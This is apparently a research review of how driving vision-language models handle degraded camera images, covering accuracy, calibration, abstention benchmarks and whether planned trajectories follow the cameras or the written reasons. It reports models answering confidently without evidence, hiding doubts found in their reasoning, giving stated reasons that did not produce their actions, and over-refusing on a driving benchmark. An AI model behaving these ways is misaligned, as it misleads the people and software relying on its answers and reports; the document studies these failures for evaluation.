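Glare destroys information by pushing two different pixels to 255, whereas this fog only shrinks the difference between them. In a full-size nuScenes frame, the weakest glare turns a fairly dark pixel (brightness 100) white within about 150 pixels of its centre, an area of up to 5% of the frame. The strongest does so within about 400 pixels, or up to 35% of the frame. Motion blur mainly hurts narrow objects. With k at 30, a pole 10 pixels wide becomes a smear 39 pixels wide with a third of the contrast.

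Accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini, in percent, shows the difference:

| Model | Clear | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |

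Mammen and colleagues' fog lowered no model's score by more than 3 points. It leaves 20% to 60% of the original contrast, and the ImageNet-C fog that barely affected Fauzan and Surya's models leaves 24% to 40% on average. The questions and images differ, so the comparison is rough, but Mammen and colleagues' fog may also have been too thin to test the models properly.

On the driving theory questions, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. On STRIDE-QA Bench, no model reached 20% in any condition, and some scores rose while others fell. The 50 spatial questions are too few to rank anything, since four more correct answers raised Qwen3.5-9B from 42% to 50% under glare. Alpamayo's scores on that set aren't multiples of 2%, so the calculation must have left out some of its replies.

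Mammen and colleagues did not run a no-image control, so a steady score could mean that a model coped with the corruption or that it answered from the question alone. Both explanations fit DriveFusionQA-4B, which never lost accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini, and the steady scores of all five models on the driving theory questions. Qwen3.5-9B lost 12.6 points under glare on NuScenes-QA-mini, which is good evidence that its answers there depend on the image. If removing the image would lower its accuracy by at least that much, then fog, which lowered it by 1.5 points, took away no more than 12% of the accuracy it gains from the image.

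Mammen and colleagues took their approach to severity from *Unstructured Scene Benchmark* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which applied 20 perturbations to unstructured driving scenes with six camera views and tested seven open models. According to Mammen and colleagues, the benchmark shows that models can still give plausible answers when the images are degraded. Its multiple-choice score gives extra weight to planning questions, where a no-image baseline matters most because a cautious default answer is often correct.

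### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A model that does worse in glare is less dangerous if its confidence drops too, because other software can then give its answers less weight. Mammen and colleagues use three measures of whether confidence drops along with performance.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** compares confidence with accuracy. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

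ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

**The Brier score** is the average of (p − o)², where p is the confidence in an answer and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. A model that is always 50% confident scores 0.25, whatever its accuracy. Mammen and colleagues multiply the score by 100.

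**AUROC** is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. It is the AUC measure from the grader tests, applied to confidence. If the right answers have confidences of 95% and 80% and the wrong ones 90% and 60%, the right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Lowering every confidence by 20 points would not change the AUROC, so it can't detect overconfidence.

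Glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its ECE from 49.5 to 63.4. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so its mean confidence would have been 42.1 + 49.5 = 91.6% with clear images and 29.5 + 63.4 = 92.9% under glare. If it was underconfident in some bins, the true means were lower.

The Brier scores suggest that this assumption is nearly correct. A model with 91.6% confidence in every answer and 42.1% accuracy would score 48.9, and the published score is 47.5. The same calculation for glare gives 61.0, and the published score is 60.0. Qwen3.5-9B therefore seems to have answered about 13 fewer questions per hundred correctly under glare, while its confidence stayed near 92%.

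The same sum gives an upper limit on the mean confidence of the other models. Each cell shows the figure for clear images, then for glare.

| Model | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.5 → 63.4 | 91.6 → 92.9 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 54.7 → 63.3 | 92.7 → 93.1 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.5 → 40.4 | 74.0 → 77.6 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
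| DriveFusionQA-4B | 23.8 → 22.0 | 59.1 → 58.4 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 19.1 → 21.9 | 69.1 → 67.0 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

DriveFusionQA-4B's results show why one measure isn't enough. Under glare, its accuracy and calibration improved slightly, but its AUROC fell by almost 7 points. On the driving theory questions, its ECE was the lowest of the five models, at 11 to 14, but its AUROC stayed within 2 points of chance. Its confidence on those questions was fairly close to its accuracy on average, but useless for picking out the wrong answers.

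Unlike the other two measures, the AUROC figures use VAUQ, a confidence score that combines how widely the model spreads its probability with how much the most relevant parts of the image contribute to the answer. Three of the models kept an above-chance AUROC on NuScenes-QA-mini under several corruptions, and Mammen and colleagues conclude that models can still make some use of degraded images. They contrast this with Xie and colleagues' emphasis on plausible answers without visual support.

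The conclusion is reasonable for the models that did worse under glare, but the AUROC supports it less than it seems to. A model that guesses from the question alone can still be more certain about the easy guesses, which would raise its AUROC above 50%. Calculating the AUROC with blank images would show how much of it comes from the question.

Fauzan and Surya found that Qwen3-VL-2B's average confidence was 82% with a blank image and 81% in the thickest fog, although its accuracy was at chance in both. The AUROC of that confidence fell from 98% at a visibility of 62.5 metres to 53% at 1.95 metres, so confidence was least useful where the model made the most errors. Three of the other four models also stayed confident in the thickest fog. The fifth, SmolVLM2, lost confidence as its accuracy fell, but it was underconfident even in light fog.

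Darkness has a similar effect. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found that severe underexposure cut Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 99% to 22% and SmolVLM's from 97% to 42%, while their confidence barely changed. The study tested small models on everyday photographs, so its results are a reason to test driving models in the dark but don't predict how those models will perform.

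### Strengthening the image while the model runs

Mammen and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining, Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA). VEA uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of the image, to find and emphasize the regions relevant to a question.

VEA had mixed results. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy under glare on NuScenes-QA-mini by 5.4 points, to about 35%, which is still 7 points below the model's clear-image score without VEA. On the same questions, it raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 8.0 points with clear images and by 3.2 to 8.5 points with damaged ones, but lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's by 1 to 4 points in every condition. Where VEA helped Alpamayo, it usually helped about as much with clear images as with damaged ones, so it seems to improve how the model uses images in general more than it compensates for damage.

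On STRIDE-QA Bench, Alpamayo lost accuracy in every condition. Mammen and colleagues attribute this to VEA adding no information about motion, which many of the questions require. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.5 to 8.6 points on the same set.

Alpamayo also gained 6.7 to 7.8 points on the driving theory questions, but its ECE, Brier score and AUROC all got worse. Part of that gain could come from a higher token limit, which may have given the model more room to reason. The paper lists a limit of 512 tokens per answer for the VEA run on those questions and 128 for the ordinary run.

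VEA added less than a second per question in most cases, but about 1.3 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B on STRIDE-QA Bench and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B. A car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in 3 seconds.

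## Testing whether a model notices missing evidence and declines to answer

A model that cannot read a foggy image does less harm if it declines to answer. To do so, it must detect that the image is damaged and judge whether the damage hides the evidence needed to answer. Xie and colleagues ran two experiments on detection with DriveBench. They mentioned the corruption in the question to see whether the answers changed, and they separately asked models what was wrong with the image.

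### Mentioning the corruption in the question

GPT-4 rewrote the DriveBench questions to mention the corruption, for example by asking about the important objects on a snowy day. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, in percentage points. The first column of figures is the mean change over all 15 corruptions.

| Model | Mean | Brightness | Fog | Camera crash | Frame lost |
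|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −8.0 | −8.7 | −9.0 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | −9.3 | −9.8 | −9.0 | −16.4 | −9.3 |
| Phi-3 | −4.5 | −4.2 | −5.0 | +3.0 | +8.3 |
| InternVL2 | −7.1 | −7.2 | −9.5 | −17.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −10.3 | −9.7 | −9.5 | −20.9 | −29.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | −6.1 | −6.7 | −9.5 | +7.2 | +11.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −19.6 | −5.8 | −14.0 | −6.1 | −18.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −0.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −9.0 |
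| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

Seven of the nine models lost between 4 and 20 points on average, and some replied that the fault made it impossible to tell how an object was moving. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models detected the corruption but mentioned it only when prompted.

The wording alone could also have produced the drop. A question that mentions fog hints that the scene is hard to see, and that hint may make a model more cautious whatever the image shows. If the models were responding to the image, mentioning the corruption should lower accuracy more where the corruption hides more. People got 12 of 15 questions right with brightened images and 5 of 15 in fog. Yet for six of the seven models that lost accuracy, the drops for brightness and fog were within 3 points of each other, which suggests that the wording caused much of the drop.

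Results for black frames are more mixed. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 21 and 30 points under the two corruptions that turn frames black, at least twice as much as under nearly all the others. It may have been responding to the missing frames, but the wording could also explain the drop, since "camera crash" is a more alarming phrase than "brightness". Qwen2-VL-72B gained 7 and 11 points under the same two corruptions, which should not happen if a model abstains when told of a fault.

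GPT-4's rewriting also altered some of the reference answers and left 5,475 perception questions, rather than the 6,000 in a full set for 15 corruptions. LLaVA-1.5-13B chose "going ahead" whatever the image showed, so its score changes of up to 2.6 points probably reflect a slightly different mix of right answers, and changes of that size in other models mean little.

The experiment lacks a clear image paired with a question that mentions fog. If mentioning fog raised abstentions from 5% to 30% on foggy images and from 2% to 25% on clear ones, the wording alone would account for 23 points of the 25-point rise on foggy images, and the fog itself would account for the other 2.

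### Asking what is wrong with the image

When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the corruption, it correctly answered 57% of the questions about weather and lighting, 44% about sensor failures, 37% about transmission errors, 34% about motion blur and 29% about external disturbances such as water on the lens. Some of the sensor questions were about how many cameras had failed. Qwen2-VL-7B had the best weather score, at 77%, while DriveLM-Agent scored below 23% in every group. GPT-4o's low score on motion blur fits its tendency to interpret blur as a sign of speed.

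Xie and colleagues emphasize the results for LLaVA-1.5. Its 13-billion-parameter version identified 62% of weather corruptions and 80% of motion corruptions, but gave the same answer to every question about moving status. They take this to mean that the model detects the damage but answers from general knowledge anyway.

The detection is less certain because the same model got only 15.5% right on external disturbances and on transmission errors. A model that favours certain answers, such as "motion blur", would also score well in some groups and badly in others. To rule that out, a tester needs to know how often the model names motion blur when the image has a different fault or none. The question "what is the current corruption?" presupposes a fault, so it can't measure false alarms.

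Recognizing snow is also not enough for a model to know when to abstain. A car may be easy to see in light snow, and then the model should answer. It would be more useful to ask the model whether the object at the given coordinates is clear enough to show which way it is moving, using the same wording for clear and damaged images.

GPT-4o mentioned the low light in a darkened scene without any hint in the question, so the claim that models mention damage only when prompted does not hold for all of them.

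### Whether models hold back what they detect

Research outside driving offers better evidence that models detect missing information without reporting it. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of test cases made from simulated physics scenes. One case in each pair has a definite answer. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before the outcome is settled, or the question itself can't be answered. The study tested sixteen models, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

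The answerable cases serve as a control, which DriveBench lacks. The table shows how often each of four models abstained, as a percentage, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the instruction.

| Model | Unanswerable cases | Answerable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 → 83 | 1.5 → 4.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 → 64 | 0.7 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 → 39 | 1.1 → 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 → 76 | 2.8 → 25.6 |

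With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro abstained often when it was justified and very rarely when it wasn't. A suggestive prompt alone can't explain this, because it would have increased both kinds of abstention. These models could tell when evidence was missing but mostly didn't say so unless told to. Gemma 4 E4B became more cautious whether or not abstaining was justified, so much of its apparent improvement came from the prompt's wording.

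Pramono and colleagues also trained probes on the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe trained on one kind of scene could separate answerable from unanswerable cases in another, with an AUROC of up to 91%. They chose the best layer using labels from the second kind of scene, so this figure is somewhat inflated. They could also make the model abstain more often or less often by shifting its internal state along a single direction at one layer, which suggests that the signal can affect the output.

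In 24% of a sample of unsupported answers from the thinking version of Qwen3-VL, the written reasoning contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Anyone testing a driving model that writes out its reasoning should therefore check both the reasoning and the answer for doubts.

The sixteen models detected impossible questions, such as one about a ball of a colour that wasn't in the scene, about four times as often as they detected missing visual evidence. Asking a driving model about a car that doesn't exist is therefore an easier test than asking about a car hidden by fog.

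Abstention also depends heavily on the exact instruction. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. They kept each image and question the same and changed only the instruction.

- An instruction to refuse when the image lacks evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points.
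- An instruction to refuse any request that "should not be answered", with no mention of evidence, raised them by 18 to 41 points.
- An instruction to refuse only harmful requests changed them by between −2 and +13 points.

For the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, the general instruction had a larger effect than the evidence instruction (41 points versus 27). Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it raised the abstention rate by 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and lowered it by about 8 points for both InternVL3 models, so an abstention rate is hard to interpret without the full prompt.

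None of the 900 questions could be answered from the image, so the study can't show whether a model that refuses more often is better at noticing missing evidence or just more willing to refuse. It does usefully sort refusals by the reason the model gives. Without any added instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 312 questions, citing the lack of evidence in 220 replies and giving no clear reason in the other 92.

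### The same driving question with and without the evidence

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* presents DriveAnswer, the most thorough test of abstention in driving. The benchmark has 20,151 questions about 802 nuScenes scenes. Each question appears once with camera frames sufficient to answer it and once with some critical evidence withheld. The correct response to the second version is "Abstain", which is on the list of allowed answers.

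| Question type | What it asks | What the second version withholds | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion state | Whether a road user is moving or stationary | Frames from other moments | 1,109 |
| Spatial relation | Where a road user is relative to another or to the ego vehicle | The view that establishes this | 868 |
| Temporal relation | How the relation between two road users changes | Frames that show the change | 438 |
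| Cross-view recovery | Whether another camera reveals what the main view hides | The other camera's view | 201 |
| Map relation | How a road user relates to a lane, crossing or walkway | The view that connects them | 185 |
| Decision | Whether to proceed, slow or stop | How the scene develops over time | 161 |
| Temporal recovery | Whether a nearby moment reveals what the main frame hides | The nearby frame | 29 |

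An object can stay in view while the evidence about it disappears. For example, a single frame may show a pedestrian clearly but not whether the pedestrian is walking. In about 60% of the questions with tracked objects, every object the question mentions is still visible after the evidence has gone. A rule that used hidden labels and abstained only when an object was out of view handled just 37% of the question pairs correctly.

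Whether evidence is sufficient is partly a matter of judgement. A reviewer looked at 120 questions, 20 from each type except decisions, and agreed that the first version gave sufficient evidence in 117 cases and that the second gave insufficient evidence in 117. The reviewer also found nine questions that didn't make clear which object they meant. DriveBench uses a different standard for sufficiency, since it expects a model to infer an object's moving status from one frame.

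#### Five measures and five models

DriveAnswer reports how often a model answers correctly with the evidence, how often it abstains without it, and how often it does both for the same question (matched-pair success). It also reports two error rates. The unsupported commitment rate is the share of questions that a model answers without the evidence, and the unnecessary abstention rate is the share on which it abstains despite having the evidence.

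The main results cover 2,830 test questions from 38 scenes and leave out the decision questions. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the results for each question type.

| Model | Right with evidence | Abstained without it | Both | Answered without evidence | Abstained despite evidence | Answered without evidence, motion questions excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
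| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3 | 69.5 | 44.4 | 30.4 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 50.7 | 11.8 | 20 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4 | 44.1 | 13.7 | 55.9 | 13.2 | 31 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6 | 41.0 | 14.1 | 59.0 | 17.4 | 34 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5 | 29.3 | 8.6 | 70.6 | 6.6 | 52 |

The models answered without sufficient evidence in 30% to 71% of cases, even though "Abstain" was one of the options. More than half of these unsupported answers came from the motion questions. Four of the five models said whether a road user was moving or stationary in at least 95% of cases where the frames couldn't show it, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 55%. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on how many motion questions the test contains.

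The models did worse on the decision questions. Four never abstained when the evidence was missing, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B abstained in only 2.5% of cases. But a moving car has to act, and slowing down is often sensible when the evidence is poor. The test counts both "slow" and "proceed" as failures, so it doesn't show how many of these answers would have been dangerous. Many of the decisions also depend on frames from after the moment in question, which a car on the road would not have.

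Gemma-4-12B's results show why testing a model without images isn't enough. It almost always abstained when it had no images, yet it answered 30% of the time when it had some images but not the ones it needed. Software outside the model can detect a dead camera, but that check wouldn't catch these cases because every camera was working.

DriveAnswer also asked the models to draw boxes around the objects that support each answer. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the reference box is at least half the total area the two cover. Gemma-4-12B got the answer, the choice of whether to abstain, and every box right on 21.6% of questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 7.5%. The other three models scored almost zero because hardly any of their boxes matched, perhaps partly because the coordinate format was unfamiliar. The models drew the boxes in a separate step, so even a perfect box doesn't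 show that the model used that object to reach its answer.

### Why Qwen3-VL-8B's joint success is only 17%

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 54.81% of the questions correctly with the evidence and abstained on 49.26% without it. If the two were independent, it would do both on 27.0% of questions (0.5481 × 0.4926), or about 764. It did both on 17.42%, or 493 questions.

Qwen3-VL-8B tends not to abstain on the questions it can answer when it has the evidence. Of the questions it got right with the evidence, it also answered 68% without it. Reporting 55% accuracy and 49% abstention side by side would hide this, and a reader might assume that the model both answers correctly with the evidence and abstains without it about half the time.

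Most of the gap comes from differences between the types of question. The table repeats the calculation for each type, in percent.

| Question type | Right with evidence | Abstained without it | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion state | 83.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Spatial relation | 31.2 | 92.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 |
| Temporal relation | 34.0 | 49.8 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| Cross-view recovery | 51.7 | 100 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
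| Map relation | 43.2 | 68.7 | 29.7 | 26.0 |
| Temporal recovery | 82.8 | 100 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

The fourth column averages 18.5% when weighted by the number of questions, close to the measured 17.4%, so question type explains about 8.5 points of the 9.6-point gap. Qwen3-VL-8B is good at motion questions and almost never abstains on them. It answers few spatial questions correctly, but usually abstains on them when it should.

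The model does respond to missing evidence on some types of question. It abstained in 69% of cases on map questions without the evidence and in fewer than 1% with it, and in 92% of cases on spatial questions without the evidence and 18% with it. On motion questions, it abstained in only 1.7% of cases without the evidence and 0.1% with it. A developer who saw only the overall figures might try to make the model more cautious in general, but the main problem is that it judges motion from a single moment.

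### What training on withheld evidence achieved

Fine-tuning on such pairs cut Qwen3-VL-8B's unsupported answers from 50.74% to 1.70% and raised its joint success from 17.42% to 82.86%. Its rate of abstaining when it had the evidence fell from 11.8% to 1.7%, so it had not simply learned to refuse more. Gemma-4-12B improved in the same way.

A separate run, also starting from the original model, added training in drawing boxes. This raised the share of questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B got the answer, the abstention and every box right from 39% to 62%, but the model abstained about as often. Without box training, the model learned when to answer better than it learned to answer correctly. When it had the evidence, it was right on only 58% of map questions and 53% of temporal ones.

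The test and training questions come from different scenes, but the same procedure produced both from the same dataset, so a shortcut learned in training could also work on the test. For motion questions, the version without the evidence keeps a main frame and drops the frames from other moments, so it probably contains fewer images. A model could learn to abstain whenever it receives images from only one moment or one camera view, regardless of what they show.

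The results are consistent with that shortcut. After training, both models abstained on 100% of the second versions in the four types that withhold other moments or camera views. On spatial and map questions, where the number of frames should be a weaker clue, they abstained on 95% to 99%. The no-image check doesn't rule out the shortcut, because it used Gemma-4-12B before training. A better check would give the trained models black frames with the same camera names and times. If they still answered the first version and abstained on the second, they would be relying on the list of frames.

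Such a shortcut would fail in fog, when a car receives all its frames but each shows less than usual. DriveAnswer doesn't test this, because it withholds views and leaves the images undamaged.

Studies of everyday images give mixed evidence on how well models handle degraded input. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), models that could reject an image rejected ambiguous corrupted ones and were nearly always right about the rest. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gives a less encouraging example, in which Claude had to say where a photo was taken as the blur increased. With the clear photo, it named the right bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence. At blur levels 1 to 3, it named only the city, and its confidence fell from 80% to 70%. At level 4, it wrongly answered Lake Como in Italy, with 75% confidence.

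A less specific answer can be a reasonable alternative to abstaining. "A vehicle ahead, type unclear" is more useful to a planner than a refusal. The Kyoto example shows that a model may go from a less specific answer to a wrong one, and a grader should mark the two differently.

### Refusing too much

A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions is not enough, because a car can't use a model that declines most questions. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA marked 97% of unanswerable questions as unanswerable, the highest rate of the four models tested, but it also marked 97% of answerable questions that way. Gemini Flash identified 60% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly marked 15% of the answerable ones as unanswerable.

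Pramono and colleagues use a score that penalizes both kinds of error:

score = accuracy × (justified abstention rate − unjustified abstention rate)

Accuracy here is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly, and a negative difference counts as zero. A model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that never abstains. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 16 models tested, at 0.29 out of 1. DriveAnswer's matched-pair success is also zero for both extremes, and it can reveal problems like Qwen3-VL-8B's because it checks each question separately. Neither score shows which kind of error a model makes, so a report should also give the separate rates.

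Excessive refusal has affected results on a driving benchmark. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026) tested more than 25 models on short sequences of driving images. It excluded Gemini-2.5-Pro because the model gave no answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o scored 42%, below the smaller GPT-4o-mini's 55%, because it often chose "none of the above".

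Brusnicki and colleagues suggest that stronger safety filters in the larger models caused the problem, and conclude that such filters make some models unsuitable for driving evaluations. They didn't test this directly. They tried other prompts but rejected them to keep the conditions the same for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly abstained on only 1.5% of the answerable cases in *TRAPSBench*, so it doesn't refuse visual questions in general. The driving prompt, the required answer format or the way Brusnicki's team ran the model could have caused the problem.

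Some of GPT-4o's refusals may have been right. The questions included whether the car was accelerating, and some inputs were a single frame, which can't show acceleration. Others were only 160 by 90 pixels. The benchmark still marked "none of the above" as wrong in those cases, because the reference answers came from captions of the original videos. Leaving Gemini-2.5-Pro out of the results hides a failure that a car developer would want to know about. Keeping the model in and reporting its refusals as a separate count would be more informative.

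Training a model to refuse can also produce replies that refuse and answer at once. Suresh and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on refusals raised refusal rates from 14–35% to 88–95%. In the worst case, 31% of the fine-tuned model's replies combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. A driving model might reply, "I cannot see the junction clearly, but it is safe to proceed," and a planner that extracts an action from the text might act on the second half. The fine-tuned models never refused to describe an image, which is reassuring, but the test was easy because almost any image can be described.

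Half of DriveAnswer's cases lack the necessary evidence, but the share might be far smaller in ordinary driving, which would also change the balance between missed and unnecessary abstentions. If the share were 1% and Qwen3-VL-8B kept the rates it reached after training, then out of 10,000 questions it would abstain on about 98 of the 100 that lack evidence and about 164 of the other 9,900. More than 60% of its abstentions would be unnecessary, and so would most of the slowdowns if the car slowed each time the model abstained.

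## Testing whether the driving and the stated reasons depend on the cameras

A driving VLA can write that it cannot see the junction and still plan a path straight through it. Grading its written answers won't reveal this, so the tester also has to change the model's inputs and measure how far the planned trajectory moves.

| Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Blank all the cameras | Does the path depend on the images at all? |
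| Remove one object from the images | Do the path and the reasons respond to that object? |
| Edit the written reasons before the model plans | Does the path depend on what the reasons say? |
| Withhold or alter the ego history | How much of the path comes from the car's own recent motion? |

The usual measure of movement is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points on two trajectories of H points each:

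ADE = (1/H) × Σ ‖w_t − w′_t‖

Two paths that are 0, 1, 2 and 5 metres apart at four successive points have an average displacement error (ADE) of 2 metres. Driving benchmarks usually compare a model's path with the one a human driver took, so their ADE measures error. Intervention tests compare two paths from the same model, before and after the change, so a high ADE means only that the path moved.

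Average displacement error (ADE) can differ greatly depending on whether it compares a model's path with the human path or with the model's own path from clear images. If a model plans a path 1 metre to the left of the human path with clear images and 1 metre to the right with black ones, its error against the human path is 1 metre both times, although its own path has moved by 2 metres. Anyone who reports that blanking the cameras "did not change the ADE" should state which two paths they compared.

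### Planning from the car's own motion

Researchers first found weak dependence on the cameras in planners that use no language. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, blanked all the cameras of VAD, a planner that also receives the car's speed and acceleration. VAD could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly changed. Setting the speed input to 100 metres per second produced absurd paths. A small network given only the car's motion and a driving command, with no images, had an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, another leading planner.

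This works because a car's speed and direction change little in three seconds and the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. The images still helped keep planned paths from hitting the edge of the road, which distance from the human path didn't capture. The network without images planned paths that hit the edge 2.93% of the time, compared with 1.59% for UniAD.

VLMs trained to drive can learn the same shortcut. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a dataset of real drives. The full version received camera images along with text giving the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal, and it learned to write its reasons before its planned path. Other versions lacked some of these elements.

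The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second plans. The open-loop score compares the plan with the recorded drive. The closed-loop score comes from a simulator that carries out the plan among road users who don't react to it.

| Version | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and navigation text, written reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same without written reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
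| Motion and navigation text only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasons, without the recent path | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasons, without any motion or navigation text | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The version that never received an image scored as well as the full one. Song and colleagues also altered the full version's images and written reasons after training. Its open-loop score fell only to 91.86 with cropped and noisy images, and to 92.36 with images of a contradictory scene. It scored 92.39 when they replaced the decision in its written reasons with an incompatible one from another scene.

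Their explanation, the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, is that training produces the reasons as a by-product, while the planned path comes mainly from the text about the car's motion and route. Two tests on a version with extra reinforcement learning support this. Adding a false sideways speed of 10% of the car's forward speed moved the end of the planned path by an average of 5.89 metres, about twice as far as the false speed alone would carry the car. Mirroring the car's recent path from left to right reversed the planned manoeuvre, but in every case they inspected, the written reasons still justified the original direction.

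A stated reason can therefore fit the image without having produced the action. For example, the model may generate a correct explanation of why the car should turn left in the scene while the car turns right.

The study is less conclusive about how little the images matter. Song and colleagues report scores for the disturbed inputs but not how far the paths moved, and a path can move without lowering the score. They also did not train a version that lacked both images and motion text, so it is unclear how much the images contributed to the 79.19 in the last row. Because they trained these planners themselves, the results may not apply to models with other inputs and training.

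### Editing the reasons of four driving models

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing separately trained models can't show whether one model's path depends on its own words. Song and colleagues' swapped-decision run does change a fixed model's words, but it covers only one model and one kind of edit.

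Manalu and colleagues tested four released models without retraining them: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They used 799 DriveLM validation scenes and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's dataset of real drives, and ran each test with three random seeds. The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the model write its reasons and plan a path.
2. Edit the reasons, keep every other input the same, and have the model plan again.
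3. Do the same with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.
4. Subtract the movement caused by the paraphrase from the movement caused by the edit.
5. Divide the result by the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

Suppose an edit that changes the meaning of the text moves the path by 1.0 metre, a paraphrase moves it by 0.4 metres, and blanking the cameras moves it by 3.0 metres. The effect of the changed meaning is 1.0 minus 0.4, or 0.6 metres, which is 20% of the camera effect. Without the paraphrase as a comparison, a model that reacts to any change of wording would appear to follow the meaning.

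The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the camera effect, calculated from the published distances. "Filler" replaces the reasons with meaningless characters of the same length. The last three edits change the decision by replacing it with one from another scene, negating it with a fixed template, or having a language model rewrite it.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene | Negated | Rewritten | Camera effect (m) |
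|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its content. Alpamayo-1.5 did the opposite, and all three changes to the decision moved its path. Rewriting the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", had the largest effect and moved the path 19.46% as far as blanking the cameras did.

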